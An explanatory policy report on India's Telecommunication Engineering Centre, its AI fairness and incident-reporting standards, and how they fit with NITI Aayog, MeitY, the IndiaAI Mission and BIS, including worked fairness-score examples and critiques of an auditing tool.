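# India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre and its AI standards within Indian AI governance

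## What is TEC, and what do its AI standards ask for?

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications. It writes telecom standards and specifications and handles testing and certification, according to Startup India's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC)*, a government page. In 2022 it also began working on artificial intelligence (AI). It issued a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023 and one for recording AI incidents in 2025. It has also been developing a standard for robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors, changing conditions and attack.

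TEC answers to the Department of Telecommunications (DoT), whose website lists it as an attached office. The site lists the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) separately, as a statutory body, meaning one established by law. Even the press confuses the two. *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) is about a TEC standard. TRAI regulates telecom operators, and on 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). Operators such as Airtel and Jio would be directly responsible for whatever goes wrong with the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, and would have to report serious failures to TRAI, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). TEC's role is narrower. OpenGov Asia's *India advancing responsible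 AI* describes it as the officially recognised standards-setting organisation for telecom and related information technology. Its AI standards provide operators with a method for checking fairness or a form for recording a failure.

Several other Indian bodies work on AI. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published principles for responsible AI in 2021. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI and released the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme under MeitY, funds computing power, data, models, skills and safety work. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, part of the Mission, researches and tests AI safety and drafts safety standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) is the national standards body, and its committee LITD 30 handles AI.

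A standard is a written set of requirements or methods that different people can apply in the same way. It is voluntary when no law requires it, although a customer may still insist on it in a contract. Conformity assessment is the testing or auditing that shows whether a product or system meets a standard, and either the maker or an outside auditor can do it. Some of TEC's requirements are compulsory. In February 2025 the government made TEC's "Essential Requirements" the applicable standard for a list of telecom equipment (Telecommunication Engineering Centre, *Telecommunication equipment under Phase VI of MTCTE*, 2025). The AI standards were voluntary at first.

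Avinash Agarwal, an official at TEC and later at DoT, co-wrote the main technical papers on both finished AI standards, so the papers are good evidence of how the methods work but weak evidence that the methods work well.

### The fairness standard

TEC opened a consultation on 22 February 2022 and closed it on 8 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. The stated aim was public trust. Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems* reports that TEC cited AI's spread well beyond telecom, into healthcare, farming, finance and surveillance, and its use by government offices to deliver services. TEC asked how to classify systems for a fairness check, which types of bias to look for and which metrics companies already used. NASSCOM (2022), the trade association of India's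 software industry, sent its answers on 29 March.

A draft followed on 29 December 2022. Commenting on it, NASSCOM asked TEC to remove the notes beside the risk checklist, which it said might prejudice the auditor, and to consider labels showing a product's fairness score. It also suggested trying the draft on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to verify air passengers' identities. TEC issued the final text in 2023 as TEC 57050:2023, the Standard for Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems.

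Fairness has many definitions. The standard's metrics mostly compare the results a system gives to different groups, such as men and women or people from different regions. The characteristic that separates the groups is called the "protected attribute", and the group that tends to do better is called the "privileged" group. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) describe a three-step assessment in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*.

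The assessor rates a system's bias risk by filling in a questionnaire about the data, the model and the setting in which the system will run. The questions cover social prejudice in the training data, bias from design choices, and bias that emerges when the system is used in new conditions. The answers put the system at high, medium or low risk. That level helps determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied it must be and how large a gap is acceptable.

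**Metrics and thresholds.** The assessor chooses metrics that suit the system's use and sets a threshold for each. This step leaves the most room for judgement because the common metrics measure different things. Statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in how often they get the favourable outcome. Equal opportunity difference is the same gap, measured only among people who merited that outcome.

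**Testing.** The assessor runs the system, computes the metrics for each protected attribute and tries scenarios that might reveal hidden bias. Testing is meant to happen before and after deployment. TEC supplies a report template.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a telecom operator uses software to sort customer complaints into urgent and ordinary. The operator worries about rural customers, so the protected attribute is where the customer lives, and urban customers are the privileged group. The assessor chooses statistical parity difference as the metric and sets a threshold of ±0.10. In a test on 2,000 complaints, half from each group, the software marks 300 urban complaints (30%) and 180 rural ones (18%) as urgent. The difference is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, which is outside the threshold, so the system fails.

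But perhaps rural customers sent in fewer urgent complaints. To find out, the operator's staff would have to mark the truly urgent complaints by hand and compare what share of them the software caught in each group. A system can fail on statistical parity and pass on equal opportunity, and the verdict then depends on which metric the assessor chose.

### How the rating works

The standard combines the separate metrics into two numbers, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. Both come from an earlier paper by Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. The Bias Index (BI) covers one protected attribute:

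BI = √[ ((M₁ − M₁′)² + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ′)²) / n ]

M₁ to Mₙ are the values of the n metrics. M₁′ to Mₙ′ are their ideal values: 0 for a metric that is a difference between two groups, 1 for a metric that is a ratio. The Fairness Score (FS) then covers the whole system, with its m protected attributes:

FS = 1 − √[ (BI₁² + … + BIₘ²) / m ]

A perfectly fair system has a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. The 2022 paper proposes a tolerance of 10%, so that a score from 0.9 to 1.0 indicates a fair system, though 0.9 is not the official pass mark. The paper recommends a narrower or wider band depending on the use, and cites an American hiring rule that tolerates a gap of 20%.

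In the invented complaints example, using statistical parity difference as the only metric gives a Bias Index of 0.12 and a Fairness Score of 0.88. An assessor could also add disparate impact, which expresses the same comparison as a ratio. That ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, which is 0.40 short of the ideal. The Bias Index would then rise to √[(0.12² + 0.40²) / 2], about 0.30, and the Fairness Score would drop to 0.70, even though the software and data are the same. Agarwal and colleagues maintain that the Fairness Score can compare systems even where assessors used different metrics, but that is hard to reconcile with this result.

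Their own experiments show the same sensitivity. They trained a standard type of model on seven versions of three public datasets, computed two metrics on the training data and three on the model's predictions, then calculated the scores. On American census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000, the score was 0.65. The Bias Index was 0.19 for race, 0.31 for gender and 0.49 for marital status, so the method did identify the attribute with the most bias. Balancing the data for marital status raised the score to 0.89. On a health insurance dataset, the paper finds no significant gender bias, and four of the five metrics are close to zero. But the score is 0.888, below the paper's own threshold, because the ratio metric was 0.75.

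The German credit data is the most awkward case. The model predicts who is a good credit risk, and the protected attribute is sex.

| Metric | Computed on | Ideal | Original data | Data balanced by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | training data | 0 | −0.085 | 0.000 |
| Disparate impact | training data | 1 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Equal opportunity difference | predictions | 0 | 0.068 | −0.089 |
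| Equal mis-opportunity difference | predictions | 0 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Average odds difference | predictions | 0 | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| **Fairness Score** | | 1 | 0.896 | 0.914 |

After balancing, the system crosses 0.9 and counts as fair. The first two metrics became perfect only because the researchers balanced the training data to make them so. In the model's actual predictions, the gaps in correct approvals (equal opportunity) and wrongful approvals (equal mis-opportunity) both grew slightly. The average odds figure improved because it averages those two gaps, which now point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Without the training-data metrics, balancing lowers the score from 0.896 to 0.888. This matters because the predictions, not the training data, directly affect loan applicants.

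The 2022 paper identifies other weak points. If a developer refuses to share the training data, the auditor has to skip the checks on it, and the certificate should disclose that. A system that keeps learning in use needs periodic recertification. The paper also leaves open who decides which attributes deserve protection, and acknowledges that someone could choose the privileged and unprivileged groups to get a good result.

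An assessor also needs to know which version of the formula a tool uses. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an IndiaAI-funded, open-source tool that carries out the standard's three steps. It rates risk on five levels, while the standard uses three. More seriously, its Bias Index measures distance from a "baseline fair model", while the 2022 formula measures distance from the ideal value. In the tool's trial on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending, that baseline had a statistical parity difference of 0.187. The model the researchers built to show racial bias had a difference of 0.106, which is closer to the ideal of zero. With such a baseline, a system with the same 0.187 gap could get a perfect score.

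### What the fairness standard leaves out

The standard has methods only for tabular data (rows and columns) and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It covers a model that sorts complaints using subscriber records, but not a chatbot or a facial recognition system. This is a big gap for a standard that aims to build public trust in AI generally, and it has grown as language models have spread.

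The 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues proposes methods to fill this gap. For images, an assessor could record visible traits such as age and gender in a table and check which groups are missing, or test a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. For text, one technique checks whether a word like "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she" in the model's numerical representation of words. Another swaps the gendered words in a test set and checks whether performance changes. For large language models, the assessor could compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or measure the tone of its text about different groups. These are established research techniques, and the paper doesn't set a threshold for any of them.

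Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that work on the extension was continuing in September 2025. They also describe certification against the fairness standard as being at an early stage, with proposals for universities to act as independent assessors.

### The incident standard

TEC's other finished standard, TEC 57090:2025, covers how to record AI incidents. Its full title is "Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure". A schema is the list of fields that every record in a database has, and a taxonomy is the set of categories allowed in a field. If two companies use the same schema and taxonomy, someone can combine their records and look for patterns.

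The draft standard became public in June 2025. Grover (2025), who saw the document, reported in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that it aimed to record and classify AI failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions. Bansal reported the release of the finished standard on 24 December 2025. The central government then notified it in the official Gazette, in a notice dated 17 April 2026 and published on 24 April (Telecommunication Engineering Centre, 2026). The notice gives the standard's number and title but does not spell out any duty to report.

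Agarwal and Nene (2025) explain the thinking behind the design in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. The paper's title nearly matches the standard's, and its schema contains every field that Hi-Network's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* attributes to the 2025 draft: the AI application, cause, location, sector and severity. TEC may have changed details of the schema before issuing the standard.

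Agarwal and Nene started from two public collections, the AI Incident Database, with 759 incidents in September 2024, and the AIAAIC Repository, with 1,009. Their formats differ, as the AI Incident Database has no field for the application's name or the sector, and AIAAIC has none for a summary or the people affected. Their definitions of an incident also differ. AIAAIC includes smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene would leave out because no AI application caused it.

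The schema has 30 fields. Four hold details about the person who submits the report and are not public. The other 26 cover what happened, when and where, whom it affected, which application and version was involved, and who built and deployed it. Six of these 26 are in neither of the older databases: the application's version, the incident's severity, its causes, and harm to property, to mental health and to human rights.

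The taxonomy supplies the choices:

- **Severity** has four levels. Critical means something like a nationwide outage, high a significant disruption, moderate a regional outage, and low a brief slowdown.
- **Cause** can be a misconfigured AI system, an error in predictive maintenance (software that forecasts when equipment will break), a security vulnerability, or human error in design or oversight.
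- **Harm** can be physical, environmental, psychological, reputational or economic. It can also affect property, legal standing or human rights.

Two further lists cover the type of incident and the part of the network affected. Suppose maintenance software misses a failing switch and a region loses its phone service for an afternoon. The record would show a predictive maintenance failure in the core network, of moderate severity, with economic harm. It would give the cause as "predictive maintenance error", which only repeats the type of incident. To prevent another outage, an engineer needs to know why the software missed the switch, but that explanation would have to go in the free-text summary.

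The severity scale has a similar gap. All its examples concern outages and slow service. It doesn't indicate how to grade a case where an AI system quietly gives rural customers worse service for a year without causing an outage, even though TEC's fairness standard is meant to catch this kind of harm.

### The robustness standard

TEC has also proposed a voluntary standard for rating how robust an AI system is when it runs in a telecom network or other digital infrastructure. It asked for comments by 15 December 2024, according to the trade-press report *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. In their September 2025 paper on governance, Agarwal and Nene described the standard as still under development, "along similar lines" to the one on fairness. This suggests it would also involve a risk assessment, then metrics and thresholds, then tests and a rating.

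Whether TEC has since issued it is unclear as of December 2026. The April 2026 Gazette notice lists the incident standard and a test guide for microducts, but nothing on robustness.

What exactly it would measure is also unsettled. Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, mentions the time a company takes to restore a system after an outage and the possibility that companies would certify themselves. Recovery time would be sensible for a telecom engineer to rate and easy to measure. Resistance to deliberate attack is harder to measure, because a system that withstands every attack in the test may still fail against one the testers did not think of.

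## What do NITI Aayog, MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission expect of TEC?

None of the three has given TEC a detailed brief. NITI Aayog published general principles in 2021 and assigned TEC no task. The 2025 Guidelines, which a committee wrote for MeitY, name TEC as one of two standards bodies and list broad functions for both, without deadlines. The IndiaAI Mission has funded a tool that runs TEC's fairness test, but the Mission's Safety Institute is also responsible for drafting standards and tests, some of which would overlap with TEC's.

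### NITI Aayog's principles

The principles come from Part 1 of NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India*, published in February 2021. The think tank derived them from the Constitution and Indian law. Part 1 covers only "narrow" AI, or systems built for specific tasks, so it leaves out general-purpose chatbots, as TEC's fairness standard does. *Approach Document for India*, Part 2 (Satish and Syal, 2021), published that August, discusses how to put the principles into practice.

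The table below matches the seven principles by subject with TEC's AI standards and with the seven "sutras" (guiding rules) in the 2025 Guidelines.

| NITI Aayog principle (2021) | Nearest sutra (2025) | TEC's AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Robustness standard (planned); incident standard, for failures that have already happened |
| Equality | Fairness and Equity | Fairness standard |
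| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Fairness standard, for unequal results between groups |
| Privacy and security | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability, for security only | Robustness standard (planned), for attacks; nothing on privacy |
| Transparency | Understandable by Design | None |
| Accountability | Accountability | Incident standard, which records who built and deployed a system |
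| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | People First | None |

TEC therefore has no standards on privacy, transparency or human values. The lack of a transparency standard matters most for the people a system affects. If software marks a customer's urgent complaint as ordinary, the customer may want to know why, and can't learn that from a good Fairness Score for the whole system.

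It is unconfirmed whether the fairness standard cites NITI Aayog's principles. The two are similar in that NITI Aayog wanted safeguards to vary with the risk of each application, and TEC's assessment begins with a risk rating. But Prakash and colleagues connect the standard to "national research priorities and the Bharat 6G vision", India's plan for the next generation of mobile networks. NITI Aayog also did not list DoT among the ministries and regulators it thanked for their input. TEC did know about the principles, because NASSCOM mentioned them in its comments.

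### What the 2025 Guidelines say about TEC

A drafting committee that MeitY set up in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) after reviewing more than 2,500 public submissions on an earlier draft. The committee adapted its sutras from an August 2025 report by a Reserve Bank of India committee on AI in finance, rather than from NITI Aayog's 2021 principles. Two of the sutras, "Trust is the Foundation" and "Innovation over Restraint", have no close match among those principles. Under the second, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

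The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Regulators such as the Reserve Bank and TRAI would supervise AI in their own sectors, and companies would adopt voluntary measures, including technical standards. This gives a body like TEC more to do than it would have if India relied on a single new regulator.

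Still, TEC appears in only four places. The executive summary names it beside BIS as an example of a standards body. A table of institutions, which the committee labelled "illustrative", then gives both bodies the same functions:

- developing standards on matters such as AI risk taxonomies and certification
- working with global standards bodies
- standardising the procedures for testing, assessment, evaluation and validation

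The fairness standard fits the last of these well. The incident standard fits the first less closely, because a taxonomy of incidents classifies failures after they happen, while a taxonomy of risks must also include failures that nobody has seen yet. The table does not divide the work between TEC and BIS.

Annexure 3, on Indian laws and rules relevant to AI, has the fullest entry on TEC. It lists the voluntary fairness standard as issued, the robustness standard as under development and the incident standard as a draft, which was correct in November 2025. It describes all three as "structured pathways for trustworthy AI assessment" in areas such as critical infrastructure and service quality management. Annexure 5 uses the fairness standard as an example of a voluntary measure but wrongly calls it a draft, though TEC had issued it in 2023. This looks like an editing slip, since Annexure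 5 also gets TEC's name wrong.

More seriously, the committee wanted India to publish "common standards" in the medium term, with fairness as one of the subjects, but in its action plan it didn't name a body to write them or say whether TEC's fairness standard already counts as the common one. A ministry reading the 2025 Guidelines could reasonably adopt TEC's method or commission a new one.

Avinash Agarwal, who co-wrote TEC's main papers, is one of the eleven people on the committee's membership list, where he appears as a deputy director general at DoT. It is unconfirmed whether he was a full member or the list's "Invitee Member". In either case, his inclusion makes the favourable description in Annexure 3 weak evidence that anyone outside TEC's circle had examined the standards and found them good. NITI Aayog was also linked to the committee, through two of its fellows, Debjani Ghosh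 and Amlan Mohanty.

### Fairness, from principle to test

Fairness is the subject that NITI Aayog, MeitY and TEC have all worked on, so it shows how much a standard has to contribute.

NITI Aayog supplied the legal grounding for fairness in AI. It also warned in its paper that biased systems could prejudice decisions against parts of the population and that wrong decisions could exclude people from services and benefits. It cited an American system for allocating healthcare that discriminated against Black patients. But engineers cannot work out what to measure from a principle of equality alone. NASSCOM raised this objection with TEC, saying that neither NITI Aayog nor any other government body had adopted an official definition of fairness and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures.

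Under the sutra on fairness, developers should also design and test AI systems so that the outcomes are fair and do not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. The glossary in the 2025 Guidelines defines fairness as freedom from "harmful bias or discrimination", and bias as a systematic difference in treatment. The committee did not specify how large a difference has to be before it is harmful.

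TEC's standard provides the calculations, which is progress because two people can now check each other's work. But NITI Aayog and MeitY left open which groups, metrics and thresholds to use, so the assessor must choose them without a democratic mandate.

Indian law could help an assessor choose protected attributes. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, the committee listed statutes that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, along with the law on wages. An assessor could start with these groups, but the list doesn't help with choosing thresholds.

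The fairness test also covers less than the principle, because comparing groups can't reveal exclusion that affects them equally. Suppose a system wrongly refuses a benefit to 20% of eligible women and 20% of eligible men. The equal opportunity difference is zero, a perfect result, yet a fifth of the people who should get the benefit don't. NITI Aayog worried about this kind of exclusion, so the assessor would need to check the system's error rate as well.

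### The national incident database

The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, so that policymakers could study the harm AI does in India. In this federated design, regulators or other authorised bodies would run their own databases and a central system would search them all, so the databases would need a common schema.

TEC's incident standard would be a natural schema for the telecom database, and parts of it could serve other sectors. The committee knew about this work, as the 2025 Guidelines list a 2024 paper by Agarwal and Nene on standardising incident reports among their references. But it did not choose TEC's schema, or any other, as the national one.

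The references also include *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a rival proposal from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that was unpublished at the time. It goes much further than a schema, proposing an independent ombudsman who would run a federated database, audit it regularly and set timelines for reporting, checking and publishing incidents. Software would gather cases from news reports and legal documents, and citizens could send in their own. Reporting would be compulsory for the developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Sector regulators could fine those responsible or order a system to be taken out of service.

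Balaraman Ravindran also chaired MeitY's drafting committee, but the committee's version is far milder. It has the federated design but no ombudsman, and it encourages confidential reporting without the threat of penalties.

There is a good case for the milder, voluntary version, since engineers write franker reports when they aren't admitting to an offence. Aviation has long used confidential reporting for this reason. But a company can choose not to report its worst failures, so the number of voluntary reports may depend more on how honest companies are than on how dangerous their systems are. TEC's schema would work under either arrangement because it sets out what a record should look like, not whether a company must file one.

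A harder problem is that the proposals disagree about what an incident is. The main text of the 2025 Guidelines uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The glossary instead defines an incident as an AI system malfunctioning or behaving unexpectedly and "potentially" causing harm. That would include a malfunction that an engineer catches before it causes harm, which the OECD definition leaves out. But it probably wouldn't include a fraudster's deepfake that works as planned, which is an incident under the OECD definition.

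Agarwal and Nene would leave the smog from xAI's gas turbines out of TEC's database, but it could also count under the OECD wording as an indirect harm from developing or using AI. The central system would then add up records that different bodies had selected by different rules, even if their database fields all matched.

The severity scales also differ. Agarwal and Nene's paper rates a brief slowdown as a low-severity incident. If an emergency call fails during that slowdown and the caller dies, Raju and Ravindran would class it as a serious incident, because their definition of "serious" includes death. TEC's record could show the physical harm in another field, but a search for severe incidents might miss the case. Someone has to reconcile these scales before regulators build their databases, because changing them afterwards would be slow and expensive.

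### The Safety Institute's overlap with TEC

The committee wanted the IndiaAI Safety Institute to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. The ten functions it suggested for the Institute include training, research on risk, and representing India in the international network of similar institutes. Two of the ten overlap with TEC's work. The Institute would work with the relevant agencies and regulators to develop draft standards, with metrics and testing frameworks. It would also promote tools for testing fairness and reducing bias.

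The word "draft" suggests that the Institute could research new tests and TEC or BIS could turn the good ones into formal standards. The 2025 Guidelines recommend that the Institute work with national standards bodies, which fits this division, but they set out no procedure for handing over a draft. It would be sensible to try this with large language models, since TEC's fairness standard has no method for them and the Institute is supposed to test AI systems for risks. For tabular data, a second fairness test from the Institute would mostly create confusion.

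It is unclear how much the Institute can do on its own. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has described it as a virtual network of institutions, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. The committee similarly proposed a hub-and-spoke structure and recommended a dedicated secretariat. A network of universities may be good at inventing tests, but maintaining a standard for years is more routine work and needs an organisation permanently responsible for it.

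### Nishpaksh

The clearest link between the IndiaAI Mission and TEC is the auditing tool Nishpaksh. Prakash and colleagues built it because, more than two years after TEC issued the standard, organisations that wanted to follow it had almost no practical tools. Of the paper's three authors, two are at IIIT Delhi, a university, and Agarwal is listed under DoT. TEC's formal role in the project is unconfirmed.

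The user first answers a survey about seven areas, including the data, the model, human oversight and the system's behaviour after deployment. The tool then helps the user choose metrics and thresholds, computes the results with 95% confidence intervals, and produces a report that follows TEC's certification template. Developers can use it to assess their own systems, as can outside auditors. It handles only tabular data, but IIIT Delhi plans to add support for other kinds of data and advice on reducing bias.

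In their trial on the COMPAS data, the researchers trained three simple models: a supposedly fair baseline and two with no fairness constraint, one using race and the other using gender. The first five rows below show their results. The last two rows show the Bias Index calculated from those results, first with the 2022 version and then with the tool's version.

| Metric (ideal value 0) | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
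|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| **Bias Index, from the ideal** | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| **Bias Index, from the baseline** | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

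The paper wrongly describes the baseline as close to parity. The baseline's normalised disparate impact of 0.753 means that one group got the outcome the model counts as favourable 75% more often than the other. The race-bias model is closer to the ideal on all five metrics. By the 2022 formula it has less than half the baseline's bias, but by the tool's formula the baseline comes out as less biased.

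The paper also has two smaller faults. It defines equalised odds as the sum of two gaps, and average odds is the mean of the same two. Both gaps have the same sign in all three models, so the equalised odds figures should be twice the average odds figures, but the paper reports them as equal. It also codes reoffending as 1 and then treats 1 as the favourable outcome, which makes it hard to know which group each model favours. Neither fault is difficult to fix, and correcting the equalised odds figures would leave the race-bias model ahead of the baseline. But an auditing tool has to get such details right, and nobody should use this one to issue certificates until its makers have corrected the baseline.

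The trial's use of COMPAS data is a further limitation. Prakash and colleagues argue that India needs its own tool because caste, region and economic background can introduce bias. The data includes none of these attributes, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the tool would find bias in an Indian system.

TEC needs the IndiaAI Mission most for datasets. The drafting committee noted that developers need reliable, representative datasets to test fairness in Indian conditions, and the Mission runs AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets and models. AIKosh had more than 9,500 datasets by February 2026, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office. A few good datasets that record caste, region and language, with proper privacy safeguards, would help the fairness standard more than another formula.

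### What exists by December 2026

The Safety Institute already existed when the 2025 Guidelines came out, but PIB still described the AI Governance Group, its expert committee and the national incident mechanism as recommendations in its February 2026 summary.

MeitY created the first of these on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) gives the group the policy coordination role that the drafting committee had proposed, and adds economic work such as assessing AI's effect on jobs and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The IT minister chairs the group, whereas the drafting committee had suggested the government's principal scientific adviser. NITI Aayog's chief executive and the secretary of DoT are members.

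Neither TEC nor BIS has a seat on the group. The drafting committee had proposed seats for TRAI and other regulators, but not for TEC or BIS, and MeitY left out the seats it had proposed. If TEC wants the group to adopt its fairness standard or incident schema, it will have to go through the DoT secretary.

On the same day, MeitY set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists the ministry's secretary as chair, alongside the director of IIT Gandhinagar, representatives of three industry bodies, and Ravindran. One of these bodies is NASSCOM, which had pressed TEC on its definition of fairness. TEC again has no seat. Ravindran's place gives the IIT Madras plan for incident reporting a more direct route to the group than TEC's schema has. It is unclear whether MeitY has started to build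 the national database.

The government has moved away from the view that India needs no AI law. In April, officials expected the new group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 9 July, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation (*Notes from the Asia Pacific region India weighs AI legislation*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). By October, Vaishnaw said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). The minister had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it was still delayed on 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced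 AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

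## How do TEC and BIS divide standard-setting at home and abroad?

BIS is responsible for AI standards in general and TEC for those in telecom, and each works with a different international body. Through its committee LITD 30, BIS helps write the standards of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) and then adopts them as Indian standards. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). TEC writes its own AI standards. DoT also draws on TEC's work in its proposals to ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states.

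In practice, the work of TEC and BIS overlaps. TEC wrote its fairness standard for AI systems in any sector, and both bodies have worked on robustness. They have no known agreement on how to divide work on AI.

### From SC 42 to an Indian standard

India can influence an SC 42 standard long before BIS adopts it. Member countries first vote on whether to develop a proposal. If most agree, experts write a working draft, and later drafts go to each country's "mirror committee", which in India is LITD 30, for comments, according to BIS guidance. As a participating member of SC 42, India must vote on every document SC 42 sends out, according to BIS's *Agenda Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024).

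The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Agenda Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) lists 21 of these votes. India voted in favour 16 times, abstained twice and opposed three proposals, on efficient training, lightweight AI systems and healthcare terminology. Some of the votes in favour were routine, such as the one to reappoint SC 42's chair.

LITD 30 also comments on the content of drafts. At its September 2024 meeting, Sharmistha Dasgupta of the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, suggested changes to a draft on treating unwanted bias. The committee agreed with her suggestions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Minutes Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024). SC 42 later published the text as ISO/IEC TS 12791, and BIS adopted it. Whether SC 42 used the Indian comments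 is unconfirmed.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work*, LITD 30 had published 32 standards on AI and big data by 25 May 2026, all of them ISO/IEC texts. The document also lists 33 standards as "under development", but these are the 32 published standards plus an older edition of one of them, so LITD 30 had nothing new in preparation.

The committee once asked a panel to develop an Indian standard on "levels of specifications for AI systems" while SC 42 was still discussing the subject. The panel was still on the agenda in October 2024, but no such standard had appeared by May 2026. Of the two bodies, only TEC has produced AI standards of its own.

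### Adopting a standard or writing one

BIS has adopted ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard on AI management systems, as the Indian Standard IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with identical text. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing whether its controls work.

BIS's committee LITD 30 invited comments before adopting ISO/IEC 42001 and agreed on its responses in September 2024. But an identical adoption leaves almost no room for changes, so anyone in India who disliked a requirement would have had to persuade the international committee, SC 42, to change it. TEC, by contrast, had the final say over its fairness standard and could accept or reject NASSCOM's suggestions without consulting another country.

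Adopting an international standard makes it easier for people abroad to recognise. A foreign customer may already know 42001 but would need someone to explain a good Fairness Score from TEC. A standard written in India is easier to adapt to Indian conditions. TEC could add guidance on caste, for example, as soon as it had a good method, whereas BIS has to wait for SC 42. BIS also has to keep up with SC 42's changes. When SC 42 revised its report on AI use cases in 2024, BIS had to revise the Indian version too.

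Price is another difference. BIS gives away the standards it develops in India but sells those it adopts from ISO and IEC. India's standard on managing AI is an adopted one, so a small company has to pay to read it.

The two standards also differ in that 42001 checks how an operator manages its AI, while TEC's tests how a system treats people. An operator could meet 42001 by naming someone responsible for every AI system and reviewing the risks each year, even if its complaint-sorting software treated rural customers worse. TEC's test could reveal this bias, but a good result wouldn't show that anyone at the operator is responsible for fixing later problems, so a careful operator would want to meet both standards.

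Certification is further along for ISO/IEC 42001 than for TEC's fairness standard, which doesn't yet have an established group of auditors. BIS has also adopted ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

TEC sometimes adopts other bodies' standards instead of writing its own. According to Corpseed's *DoT adopts TSDSI transposed 3GPP standards as national telecom standards in India*, it adopted the 4G and 5G specifications of 3GPP, the international partnership that develops mobile network standards, without technical changes. TEC could have considered the same approach for bias, because SC 42 had published a report on bias three months before TEC began its fairness consultation in February 2022.

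### Where the work on bias overlaps

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) is a technical report, so it offers information and advice rather than requirements. It distinguishes unwanted bias from the bias a system needs to do its job. For example, software that sorts complaints should favour urgent ones, but favouring urban customers would be unwanted bias.

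TR 24027 covers unwanted bias from human thinking, data and engineering decisions. One of the human sources is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The report also describes metrics for bias and ways to treat it at each stage of a system's life, from the first plans to monitoring after deployment.

Its metrics overlap with TEC's. They include equality of opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity. A system has demographic parity when its statistical parity difference is zero. In the invented complaints example, an assessor would find the same gap of 12 percentage points using either document.

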